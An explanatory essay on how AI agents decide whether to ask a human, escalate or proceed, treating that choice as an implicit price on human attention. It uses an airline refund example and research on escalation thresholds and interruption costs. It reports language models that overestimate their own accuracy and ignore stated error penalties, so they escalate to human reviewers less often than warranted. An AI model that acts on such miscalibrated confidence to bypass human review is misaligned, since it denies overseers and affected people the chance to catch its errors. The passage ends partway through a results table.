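# Who sets the price of a human's attention in the oversight of AI agents

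## The choice to ask or proceed, and the four parties it affects

An AI agent is a program, nowadays usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. It may search a database, write and run code, send messages or move money. Human oversight of an agent means that people can check, correct or stop what it does. Much of this happens while the agent is working, at points where it could pause and ask someone, who must then interrupt other work, read the case and think. An agent that asked at every step would be of little use. So every agent works with some value, explicit or implicit, for a person's attention relative to the harm of a mistake. That value affects how often the agent interrupts people and how many of its errors get through.

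### A disputed refund

Suppose an airline's website has a customer-service agent that can read bookings, apply the airline's refund rules and send money back to a card. A passenger asks it for $640 back on a non-refundable booking. The airline refunds such bookings only when it has cancelled the flight. She says that a message in the airline's app announced a cancellation, so she went home. The flight record shows that the plane left four hours late. She has not mentioned that her father was on the same booking, waited at the airport and took the late flight. The agent's refund tool works on whole bookings, so refunding her would also cancel his seat home.

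The agent can query, escalate or proceed. Querying means asking the person who gave it the task for information or permission. Here, the agent might ask the passenger for a screenshot of the message. Escalating means handing the decision to a human with authority over it, in this case a clerk in the refunds department. Proceeding means acting on its own judgement without asking anyone. The agent can proceed by refusing the refund as well as by paying the $640, but refusal is easy to overlook because it leaves the airline's accounts unchanged.

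Proceeding seldom looks like a decision at all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat every action of an agent, whether it calls a tool, writes a reply or commits a change, as an implicit choice against escalating. By that reckoning an agent that looks up the flight, finds a departure time and writes a polite refusal has made the choice three times over, and the passenger has seen no sign of it. (Their "escalate" covers queries as well, since in their set-up the person who delegates the task also receives the hard cases.)

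In the refund case, the choice between the two kinds of asking matters a lot, because a query takes the passenger's time and an escalation takes the clerk's. In other products, the same person handles both. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* illustrates the difference in its advice on human intervention, which says that a customer-service agent should escalate to a member of staff, while a coding agent should hand control back to its user. OpenAI also advises a limit on failed attempts, after which a human takes over, for instance when the agent has several times failed to understand what a customer wants. Each failed attempt uses up some of the customer's patience, so the limit determines how much of it the agent may use up before it is allowed to take the clerk's time.

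### What each party stands to gain or lose

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. It spends none of its own time on the passenger's case, but its product's reputation is at stake. An agent that keeps asking looks like a poor substitute for staff, and the airline may buy another one. The developer may also lose the airline's business if the agent pays out wrongly, or if it wrongly refuses to pay and the newspapers report it.

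The operator is the organisation that deploys and configures the agent, here the airline. Each escalation takes up some of a clerk's working day, but it lets the airline avoid paying $640 to somebody who simply missed a flight. If the agent wrongly refuses, the airline keeps the $640, at least until the passenger complains to someone who can make it pay. An airline that looked only at its own books could therefore see wrongful refusals as costing nothing, or even as income, and would have little reason to pay a clerk to catch them.

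An end user is a person who works with the agent or whom the agent serves. The refund case has two, the passenger and the clerk. The passenger loses a few minutes to a query and perhaps a day or two to an escalation, but either one improves her chance of getting the right answer. If the agent would have been right anyway, she has waited for nothing. Each escalation also delays the clerk's other cases. When the agent does not escalate, the clerk has less work at first but may still get an angry phone call later, after the decision has been made and the seat is gone.

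Finally, the father is a third party, someone the agent affects although he neither deployed it nor chose to use it. One short query to his daughter ("does the other passenger still need the return flight?") would save his trip. He would get nearly all the benefit, and she would do the work of answering. He is not in the conversation, so he cannot ask the agent to raise the question. If neither the airline nor the developer thought of people like him when they set up the agent, nothing in the conversation will prompt it to ask.

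### Attention cost and the price of attention

Attention cost is the burden a request puts on the person who receives it, in time, effort, lost concentration and delay to other work. The price of attention is the figure a system uses for that cost, openly or implicitly, when it decides whether to ask. Somebody can change the price by editing a settings file, but that doesn't change the burden on the person who receives the request.

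The price set for a person's attention can differ greatly from the actual burden of interrupting them. Escalating a case to a clerk with an empty queue on a Tuesday morning burdens people very little, but escalating the same case during a snowstorm, with four hundred stranded passengers waiting, burdens them a great deal. If the airline fixed its price in the spring, the agent will treat both moments alike. Some designers have tried to adjust the price to the circumstances. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant from Microsoft Research that read a user's incoming email and guessed whether the user wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in the calendar. LookOut chose using explicit values for each outcome, such as acting when the user wanted no help or staying idle when the user did want it. In Horvitz's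 scheme, those values can change with circumstances, so that an unwanted action counts as more harmful when the user is deep in another task and less harmful when there is spare room on the screen.

Few people who configure a refund agent will sit down and write out values like that. They will write a rule. OpenAI's guide, for example, lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should bring in a human until there is more confidence in the agent. How large is large? The airline has to fill that in. If it picks $500, the passenger's $640 goes to a clerk and somebody else's $480 does not. The airline has then judged that a clerk's minutes are worth more than the mistakes the agent will make below $500. It may never have thought of the matter in those terms, and it has put a price on attention all the same. Horvitz makes the general point about LookOut, where designers or users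 could skip the values and simply set the level of confidence at which the program asked or acted. A level chosen in this way still implies some set of values underneath. (The level below which an agent asks is its asking threshold, and a short formula connects it to the price.)

A design that states no price for a human's attention still has one, and how often the agent asks questions can reveal it. Suppose two airlines run the same agent on the same mix of disputes, but one airline's agent escalates one case in five and the other's escalates one in fifty. If mistakes cost both airlines the same, the second is putting a much higher price on its clerks' time. But infrequent questions alone don't establish a high price, because an agent may also ask rarely when it is seldom in doubt or when its mistakes are cheap to undo. A cap on the number of questions, which designers call an interruption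 budget, also contains a hidden price. Once the agent reaches the cap, the design treats one more question as worse than any mistake.

An agent that asks about everything sets the price of human attention at zero, and an agent that never asks sets it higher than that of any error. Amazon Web Services warns customers against both in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*: sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamped approvals, and sending none leads to unbounded autonomy. Reviewers rubber-stamp because of alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response to requests that come too often. A price of zero is therefore wrong even for an operator who cares only about catching errors.

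### Whose costs count, who chooses the number, who pays

Software can create work for one group and benefits for another, a problem people noticed long before AI agents. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, asked why software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) kept disappointing the companies that invested in it. One of his examples is the automatic meeting scheduler. The person calling a meeting enters a list of names, and the program searches everybody's electronic calendar for a time when all are free. This works only if everybody keeps such a calendar. Managers did, often because a secretary did it for them. Most of their subordinates did not, so the program would find their days open and book meetings on top of whatever they were doing. For the feature to succeed, the subordinates would have had to keep calendars they had no use for so that a manager could save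 a few phone calls.

Grudin argues that such features get built because the managers who approve them have good intuitions about what will help people like themselves, but poor ones about the extra work it makes for others. He found the same pattern in recorded voice messages, which are quick to record but slow to listen to because the listener cannot skim them. His 1994 article, *Groupware and social dynamics*, still lists this disparity first among eight challenges for developers, according to a summary on AcaWiki.

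Grudin recounts a second-hand story in which an employee reported a high-priority problem in a project-management system. The system then began asking the employee for progress reports to forward to the chief executive. Staff soon stopped reporting priority problems. When the system detected that they had stopped using it and alerted the administrator, they wrote small programs that occasionally opened files and changed the dates. This satisfied the monitoring but made the data worthless, and the company eventually withdrew the system. Whoever designed the requests had evidently given little thought to the burden on the people who had to answer them.

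Grudin's lesson carries over only in part, because the group software he studied failed when workers could neglect or sabotage it. He also mentions a voice-messaging system that failed at first but succeeded once people could no longer reach telephone receptionists instead. A mismatch between who does the work and who benefits makes a product fail when the people doing the work can stop using it. An airline passenger with $640 at stake cannot easily do that, and if the airline has closed its phone line, its refund agent may depend on her patience for years without ever being counted as a failure. Some legislators have noticed this problem, and US states are passing laws that guarantee customers access to a real person, according to Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

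Grudin's mismatch is between who does the work and who benefits. When an agent must decide whether to ask a human, it helps to separate three questions: whose losses the system counts when it weighs asking against the risk of a mistake, who sets the price of the human's attention, and who loses time, money or a seat once the agent has asked or gone ahead. People often conflate these questions, as if whoever sets the price must also bear the loss.

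American Airlines' rebooking software shows how the parties' interests can diverge. The software predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight in advance, without asking. In August 2026 it rebooked the *Washington Post* columnist Marc Thiessen, who complained in public. On the same day it rebooked the media consultant Beverly Hallberg, who spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning the airline to get her original booking back. *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026) explains that their original connecting flights were also late.

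When the airline chose to proceed without asking, it set the price of a passenger's attention. For the effect on passengers, American points to their average delay in reaching their final destination, which it says has fallen by 25 percent since 2023. That delay is a serious burden, but the average leaves out the time that a passenger whom the software misjudged may spend on the phone undoing its guess, which could be an hour or a whole afternoon. US compensation rules for bumping do not help that passenger, since they cover people whom an airline turns away from an oversold flight.

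None of this proves that American is wrong to rebook passengers without asking. A passenger in the air may not see a message in time, and seats on the later flight go quickly. Experienced travellers told Thiessen to stop complaining, because moving him early also frees a seat for somebody else. Elliott asks his readers whether passengers should be able to decline automatic rebooking when they buy the ticket. That would give passengers a say in whether they can be moved without being asked, but it wouldn't help those who accepted the service and were then rebooked on a bad guess.

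The three questions sometimes have the same answer, which may be why they so often get merged. Horvitz's LookOut evaluated every action by its expected value for the user. The program came with default values that the user could change, and the user also put up with any needless question or wrong appointment. Apart from the designer's role in setting the defaults, the user was the answer to all three questions, so there was little to argue about.

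Work on agents that serve many people at once also treats the costs as falling on one person. In the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, "the human" bears a labour cost when the agent escalates and an error cost when it proceeds and is wrong. This simplification is harmless for their purpose, which is to test whether a language model escalates sensibly once somebody has fixed the two costs. But in loan approval, one of their test cases, the costs would fall on different people. An employee of the lender would do the reviewing, the lender would decide how much reviewing to pay for, and a creditworthy applicant whom the agent turned down would go without the loan. In the refund case, the airline may count only its clerks' hours and its own losses, and the number it uses may be a developer's default that nobody at the airline ever checked. The passenger still has to wait when the agent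 asks, and her father still learns of a mistake only when he gets to the airport.

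## The asking threshold and the price hidden in it

A designer who knows the costs of an interruption and a mistake can calculate where to set an agent's asking threshold. Running the same calculation in reverse gives the price of a human's attention implied by an agent's behaviour.

### From four outcomes to a threshold

Horvitz worked out the calculation in 1999 for LookOut, the calendar assistant. Apart from asking the user, the program can either act or do nothing, and the user either wants help or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The paper doesn't specify the numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative.

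| | She wants help | She does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Write p for the probability that she wants help. On average, acting is worth 1.0 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), and doing nothing is worth 0.4 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p). If she wants help, acting is better by 0.6, which is the benefit of a welcome action. If she does not, acting is worse by 0.9, which is the harm of an unwelcome one. The two options are equally good when p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm. Solving for p gives the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*:

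p* = harm / (harm + benefit) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

LookOut should therefore act only if the chance that she wants help is above 60%. If she is in a hurry, doing nothing when she wants help is worse, so the threshold falls.

LookOut could also ask her first. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 if she wants help (she gets it after a short delay) and 0.9 if she doesn't (she has to say no). Applying the same formula to two options at a time gives two thresholds. Compared with doing nothing, asking has a harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.4, so LookOut should start asking when the chance that she wants help reaches 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. Compared with asking, acting has a harm of 0.8 and a benefit of 0.2, so LookOut should act without asking once that chance reaches 80%.

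The width of that band depends on how much each question lowers her utility. If each one lowers it by a further 0.1, LookOut should ask only between 40% and 70%. If the reduction is 0.2, the two thresholds meet at 60% and LookOut never asks. A designer who overestimates how much users dislike questions can end up with a program that only guesses.

### One refund, three thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a simpler version for agents built on language models. Their agent makes a prediction, estimates the probability p that it is right, and then either proceeds or hands the case to a human. Handing it over always costs the human some labour. Proceeding costs nothing if the agent is right, so its average cost is (1 − p) × the error cost. The agent should escalate when the labour is cheaper than that, which means when

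p < 1 − (labour cost / error cost)

Horvitz's formula gives the same threshold if the benefit of proceeding is the cost of the review it avoids and the harm is the cost of an error minus the cost of a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits the rule to Chow, who in 1970 described a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining to answer. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers whether its confidence is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. An agent can therefore follow the rule if it knows only whether its confidence is above the threshold.

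The version for agents assumes that the human who takes over always gets the case right. It also assigns both costs to one "human", and a small dispute shows what that leaves out. Suppose another passenger asks the airline's agent to refund the $100 she paid for a seat with extra legroom, which she says she never got. The agent is 90% confident that it should refuse. A clerk's review costs the airline $4 in wages. A wrongful refusal costs it an average of $20 in complaints and lost bookings, net of the $100 it keeps.

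| Costs the airline counts | Cost of escalating | Cost of an error | Threshold | What the agent does at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $4 | $20 | 0.80 | Refuses without asking |
| Its own and the passenger's $100 loss | $4 | $120 | 0.967 | Escalates |
| The same, and $10 for her wait | $14 | $120 | 0.883 | Refuses without asking |

If an agent's 90% confidence is accurate, it makes a mistake one time in ten. In the first row, refusing costs $2 on average and escalating costs $4, so the agent refuses. In the second, refusing costs $12 and escalating still costs $4, so it escalates. In the third, refusing costs $12 and escalating costs $14, so it refuses again. The passenger, the clerk and the evidence are the same in every row, and the decision changes because the airline counted different people's costs. The airline chose the figures each time, although the passenger is the one who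 would wait or lose her $100.

The last flip depends on the value of her wait, which nobody has measured. The agent should escalate if her wait is worth less than $8 and refuse if it is worth more. An airline could also count her wait but leave out her $100. Escalating would then cost $14, an error would cost $20, and the threshold would fall to 0.30. The agent would refuse people on little better than a guess, and the airline could justify this as saving them time.

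Designers of real systems make such choices too, often in a line or two. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe a content-moderation system that either trusts a language model's verdict on a post or video or sends it to a human reviewer. They calculate the cost of a review by multiplying the reviewer's time by an hourly rate, and the cost of an error by estimating the business lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. A review costs about 64% as much as an error, which the simple formula turns into a threshold of 0.36, so the system would trust some verdicts that were more likely wrong than right. They instead tuned the threshold on data, using a cost function that also credits the system for each error it catches, and it settled near 0.5. Harm to a person who sees a violent video, or whose harmless post is removed, counts toward the cost of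 an error only if a customer leaves as a result.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) sets the price of a user's attention by assumption. It models a chatbot that plans a holiday or drafts an email and must guess whatever the user has not told it. In the main model, the burden of one question equals the benefit of one more correctly guessed preference, though an experiment uses other ratios. The user alone bears the consequences, which is a reasonable assumption for a holiday plan. Even so, how much the chatbot should ask depends on which users the designer has in mind. Its guesses follow majority tastes, so people with unusual preferences lose most when it asks little, and a designer who cares about that inequality should make it ask more.

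### Reading the price from an agent's behaviour

Most agents built on language models contain no such figures. Their thresholds come from training, and the only way to find them is to watch what the agents do. Rearranged, the formula gives the implied cost of an error as 1 / (1 − threshold) times the cost of a review. An agent that is as likely to escalate as to proceed at 56% confidence behaves as if an error cost about 2.3 times as much as a review. For an agent that is equally likely to do either at 91%, the ratio is about 11.

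DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju looked for this threshold in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted real human decisions from past records: whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The researchers needed to know how confident a model was to find its threshold, so they supplied the confidence themselves. Each prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model made its prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to implement it or escalate.

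They ran 250 scenarios for each condition and drew a straight line through the results, plotting escalation rate against accuracy. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which its line crosses 50% escalation. The thresholds in the table below are theirs. The other two columns come from the formula, using the refund agent's $20 error in the last.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews | Implied price of a review if an error costs $20 |
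|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 | $9.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 | $8.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 | $3.80 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 | $1.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 | $1.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite ratio | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite ratio | none |

A high threshold means frequent escalation and hence a low price on human attention. The paper's introduction reverses this relationship, but its results section states it correctly. The lines for the last two models are still above 50% escalation at perfect accuracy. No ratio of positive costs can produce that, because even an enormously expensive error only brings the threshold close to 100%. A review would need to have a negative cost.

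An airline that switched from GPT-5-mini to the smaller GPT-5-nano to save on computing would cut the implied price of its clerks' time from $9.40 to $1.80. No one would have changed a setting, and the clerks would find out when their queues grew. Model size doesn't predict how often a model escalates, since the smaller GPT model escalates more than the larger one, while the reverse is true of the Qwen models. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so the spread in prices matters more than any single figure.

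A working agent rarely gets a reliable accuracy figure and has to rely on its own estimate. To infer that estimate, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the figure from the prompt, measured how often each model escalated, and found the stated accuracy at which it had previously escalated equally often. The self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models overestimated themselves in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

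Overconfidence has the same effect as a high price of attention. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if an agent overestimates its accuracy by a fixed amount, its effective threshold drops by that amount. If the airline wants its agent to escalate below 80%, but the agent overestimates its accuracy by ten points, it will escalate only when its true accuracy is below 70%, just as it would if a clerk's review cost $6 instead of $4. The airline cannot tell from the queue alone whether the agent is overconfident or the price is too high, so it doesn't know whether to improve the agent's calibration or change the price.

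### Getting an agent to follow a stated price

An operator who dislikes the implied price might state a different one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on two models by adding a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for proceeding. They counted how often each model chose correctly between escalating and proceeding.

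| What the researchers changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allowed more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Did both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs, by itself, raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points and had roughly no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, although the paper's introduction reports that it has no effect. Both models did best when they were told the costs and could also reason before choosing. More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences between them mean little.

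Fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that copy the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of one review. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film ratings, which the researchers had kept out of its training.

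Without the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. Training can thus make an agent apply a price faithfully, but somebody still has to supply the price, and the agent still needs a reliable confidence estimate.

### Whether these thresholds are really prices

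There are good reasons to distrust the dollar figures, despite their apparent precision. Several of the escalation curves rise and fall rather than falling steadily, so a straight line fits them poorly. The models may also have given the supplied accuracy figure less weight than the researchers intended, in which case the threshold reflects doubt about the evidence as well as a price. However, every model escalated less as the accuracy figure rose, a pattern that pure noise would not produce.

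*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) put this kind of inference to a harder test. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, including heart disease and diabetes. A model estimated the probability that the patient was ill in one conversation, and in a separate one it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. The researchers then calculated which relative costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best explained the model's choices.

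The implied costs were robust to noise. When the team shifted the stated probabilities by about 10%, the cost ratios for the ordinary prompt moved by at most 2.5%. The costs also accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, so they reflected a real pattern. But they changed when the team added a probability to the prompt, even one the same model had given earlier. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to that of a false alarm.

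DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured every threshold with an accuracy figure in the prompt. An agent working without one may escalate more often than its measured threshold suggests.

Models do not reliably report the costs implied by their decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked models for general cost ratios, the answers matched only 24% to 58% of each model's actual decisions. Stating the desired costs in the prompt worked better. This usually moved the implied costs in the right direction, though some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. An operator who states costs in the prompt therefore still has to check which costs the agent applies.

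Two of the models that escalated most readily for DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju behaved differently in another experiment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models answer test questions or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, with the penalty stated in the prompt. A model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident if the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident if it is 100. The models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty.

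GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick were among them. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of about 51%, but it made the choice its confidence justified in only 19% of cases. When a model abstains, unlike when it escalates, nobody takes over the question, which may explain some of the contrast. But a model with a fixed trade-off between mistakes and unanswered questions would have reacted to a thousandfold rise in the penalty.

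The wording of a prompt matters as well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that models abstain at different rates depending on whether the prompt includes a sentence of caution. Under both prompts, models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong, so the choice was not arbitrary. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that, in collective-action games, GPT-5.4 and two other models went from rejecting a suggested default to adopting it after a trivial rewording. Those games involve no escalation, but a refund agent's instructions also contain wording that somebody chose for reasons unrelated to escalation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating inferred preferences as diagnostics of a trained system, because they vary with the prompt, the model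 version and the subject.

The 91% threshold describes GPT-5-nano with one style of prompt on a handful of tasks, so it does not show that the model has a general view about the worth of people's time. It still acts as a price on the refunds clerk's attention, because she receives whatever cases the arrangement sends her, whether or not the model has a stable preference. But the airline has to measure the threshold on its own disputes, and again whenever it changes the model or edits the instructions.

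The operator could also have a fixed rule, rather than the model, decide when to ask a human. Wang and colleagues had each model report its confidence, then calculated how it would have scored if such a rule had compared that confidence with the right threshold. On the hardest test, all ten models would have scored better. The rule also requires the operator to write down the price it puts on a human's attention, where other people can see and argue about it.

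A language model is a poor source for the price of a person's attention. Some agents estimate their users' preferences by asking a language model questions such as how much a person would pay for an item. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers are consistent. If a model values one item at $30 and another at $20, it should also give $10 as fair compensation for receiving the second instead of the first. The answers were so inconsistent that no single set of values could faithfully summarise them. A designer who asks a model what ten minutes of a passenger's time is worth can expect the figure to depend on how the question is phrased.

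### When the agent escalates to another model

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a hand-over between two AI models. A small "junior" model works on a task and can pass it to a stronger "senior" one. Shaikh calls this escalation, and its cost covers the senior model's computing and the added delay, but no human attention.

Shaikh does allow for a senior who makes mistakes. If the senior is right with probability q, a junior that has finished its work should hand the task over when its confidence is below

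q − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If the senior is always right, q is 1 and this is the rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. The correction matters for human reviewers too. If the clerk gets only 92% of legroom disputes right, the threshold that counts the passenger's $100 but not her wait falls from 0.967 to 0.887. At 90%, the agent is above that threshold and would refuse her without asking. An airline that gives its clerks too little time to read each case lowers q, which gives its agent a reason to consult them less.

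The junior can also hand over a task before finishing it. It updates its estimated chance of success with each token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at a time. In Shaikh's simulation, the senior is right 90% of the time and the penalty for escalating is 15% of the penalty for an error, so the final threshold is 0.75. While the junior is still working, the best threshold stays below 0.10, because another step adds little penalty and may settle the doubt. A simpler rule that ignores the value of waiting handed over 62% of the tasks after the first token.

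Shaikh also tried early hand-over with two real coding models on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold instead of the changing one. The junior solved 62% of the tasks alone, and the senior solved 81%. Handing over partway reached 75% accuracy with 30% less computing than letting the junior finish every task and then sending the doubtful ones to the senior. At one typical setting, this method escalated 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through.

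The scheme fails when the junior is confidently wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh gave some of the failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. As these tasks rose from 0% to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. The junior escalated less often because its signals didn't distinguish these tasks from successful ones, and a lower price for the senior's time would have done little to change that.

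In Shaikh's model, the price of a hand-over is constant, no matter how many came before it. That is a fair approximation for a server with spare capacity. An operator who uses the formula for human reviewers would have to replace the constant with a value that depends on who is reviewing, what they were doing when the request arrived, and how many requests they have already answered that day.

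## What an interruption costs the person interrupted

Researchers have estimated the cost of an interruption by asking people what they would pay to avoid it and by measuring how their work and mood suffer afterward. The results differ so much that a designer can justify almost any price of attention by choosing which measure to use.

### Asking people what they would pay

Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), calculate an expected cost of interruption in dollars. A user first states how much she would pay to avoid each kind of disruption, such as a phone call or a silent pop-up, in each state of attention, such as concentrating alone, talking to a colleague or driving. Software then estimates her current state from her typing, her switching between programs, her calendar and, where available, a camera and a microphone. The expected cost is a weighted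 sum over the states:

expected cost = sum of (probability of each state × dollars she would pay to avoid this disruption in that state)

The refunds clerk can serve as an example, with invented figures.

| What the clerk is doing | She would pay to avoid a pop-up with a chime | She would pay to avoid a silent entry in her queue | Probability now | Probability in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
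| Untangling a complicated claim | $6.00 | $1.00 | 50% | 10% |
| Working through routine cases | $2.00 | $0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| Nothing urgent | $0 | $0 | 20% | 60% |

A pop-up shown now has an expected cost of 0.5 × $6 + 0.3 × $2, or $3.60. In ten minutes, when she will probably have finished the claim, it will cost $1.20. A silent entry made now costs $0.65.

Suppose the agent is 70% confident that it should refuse a refund, and a wrongful refusal costs the airline $20. Refusing then costs $6 on average. A review takes $4 of the clerk's paid time, and the disruption comes on top of that. With a pop-up now, escalating costs $7.60, so the agent refuses. With a pop-up in ten minutes it costs $5.20, and with a silent entry $4.65, so in both cases the agent escalates. An agent that can only choose between interrupting and proceeding will therefore proceed in cases where it should have asked more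 quietly, or a little later. (The sum leaves out the passenger's extra ten minutes.)

To train their software, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work and had them label each stretch of the video as a high-, medium- or low-cost time to interrupt. The resulting models identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. The models' scores are probably inflated. The researchers tested them on a random sample of two-second slices of the recordings, so most test slices had nearly identical neighbours in the training data.

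Each person's model was only 28% and 32% accurate when applied to the other person, worse than guessing. A model trained on three people together did better, at 55% and 66%. Two test subjects are too few to show how well such models transfer in general, but these results give a developer reason to worry about shipping one model of interruptibility to every customer.

A year later, *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the filming with a program that occasionally played a harp chime and opened a small window with two buttons, Busy and Not Busy. Users set the maximum number of questions per hour. After several weeks, the program's models of four Microsoft employees predicted their answers correctly 87%, 70%, 85% and 71% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always guessing "busy" would do better for someone who usually is. The employees found the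 questions somewhat annoying, so learning when to leave them alone also took some of their attention.

One user priced an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. If BusyBody estimated a 70% chance that the user was busy, the expected cost was 70 cents. The user never had to pay the dollar, so nothing tested whether the right figure was one dollar or ten. This uncertainty hardly matters when a program only decides which emails may make a noise, since the user can adjust a slider until the result feels right, but it matters a lot when an agent compares the figure with an error that would cost $20.

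Estimating the cost of interruption this way also requires watching people closely. *How Much is Your Time Worth?*, Ross's article for Microsoft Research, reports that when the team withheld a user's calendar, the learning procedure built models that relied on cameras and microphones instead. In the 2003 experiment, adding these sensors to computer and calendar data raised accuracy only from 69% to 73% for one person and from 63% to 64% for the other. The clerk might reasonably prefer a few more badly timed pop-ups to a camera on her desk, but the expected cost of interruption has no term for that preference.

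### Measuring the damage to work and mood

Stated prices depend on how well people judge their own interruptions. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), Iqbal and Bailey wanted an objective measure and chose resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task. Twelve people edited videos, corrected documents and planned routes. An experimenter watched their screens and interrupted them as they moved from one step to the next with a stock-trading decision that took about 20 seconds.

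The lag was longer when people had more to keep in mind from one step to the next, and when the next step was hard. It also depended on whether the break fell between major stages or between small steps within one. These three features explained 26% of the variation in lag. Iqbal and Bailey used them to predict which moments in two new tasks would produce short, medium and long lags, and tested the predictions on twelve other people. Typical lags were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 seconds respectively, although only 53% of individual lags fell in the predicted class.

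At a wage of $30 an hour, 1.7 seconds is worth about 1.4 cents. An operator that priced attention by resumption lag alone would have little reason to limit its agent's interruptions. But Iqbal and Bailey interrupted people only between steps, when interruptions do the least harm. Earlier studies they cite found that interruptions at random moments could make people up to 30% slower to resume, and double their errors and bad feelings, compared with interruptions between steps. Iqbal and Bailey didn't measure errors because these are hard to judge in creative work, or feelings because people's ratings would depend on what the interruption was about. Their measure of resumption lag also ends at the first mouse click, which may come well before people recover their train of thought.

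Total time on a task includes some of that slower recovery. In *Measuring the Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance in the User Interface* (2000), Bailey, Konstan and Carlis interrupted 25 people halfway through short tasks on web pages. Not counting the interruption, people took between 5% and 40% longer to finish. The delay was among the largest for adding up numbers and smallest for filling in a registration form, where it was not statistically significant. People picking out matching words from a table often lost their place and went back to the top of a column.

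In that experiment, the longer kind of interruption did no more damage than the shorter kind. A request for a quick yes or no can therefore be disruptive if it reaches the clerk while she is adding up a family's fares in her head. Shortening an agent's questions makes them quicker to answer, but may not help people recover from them any faster.

Interruptions can also make people faster. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, played a human-resources manager answering a backlog of emails. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question, either about human resources or about something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

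| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
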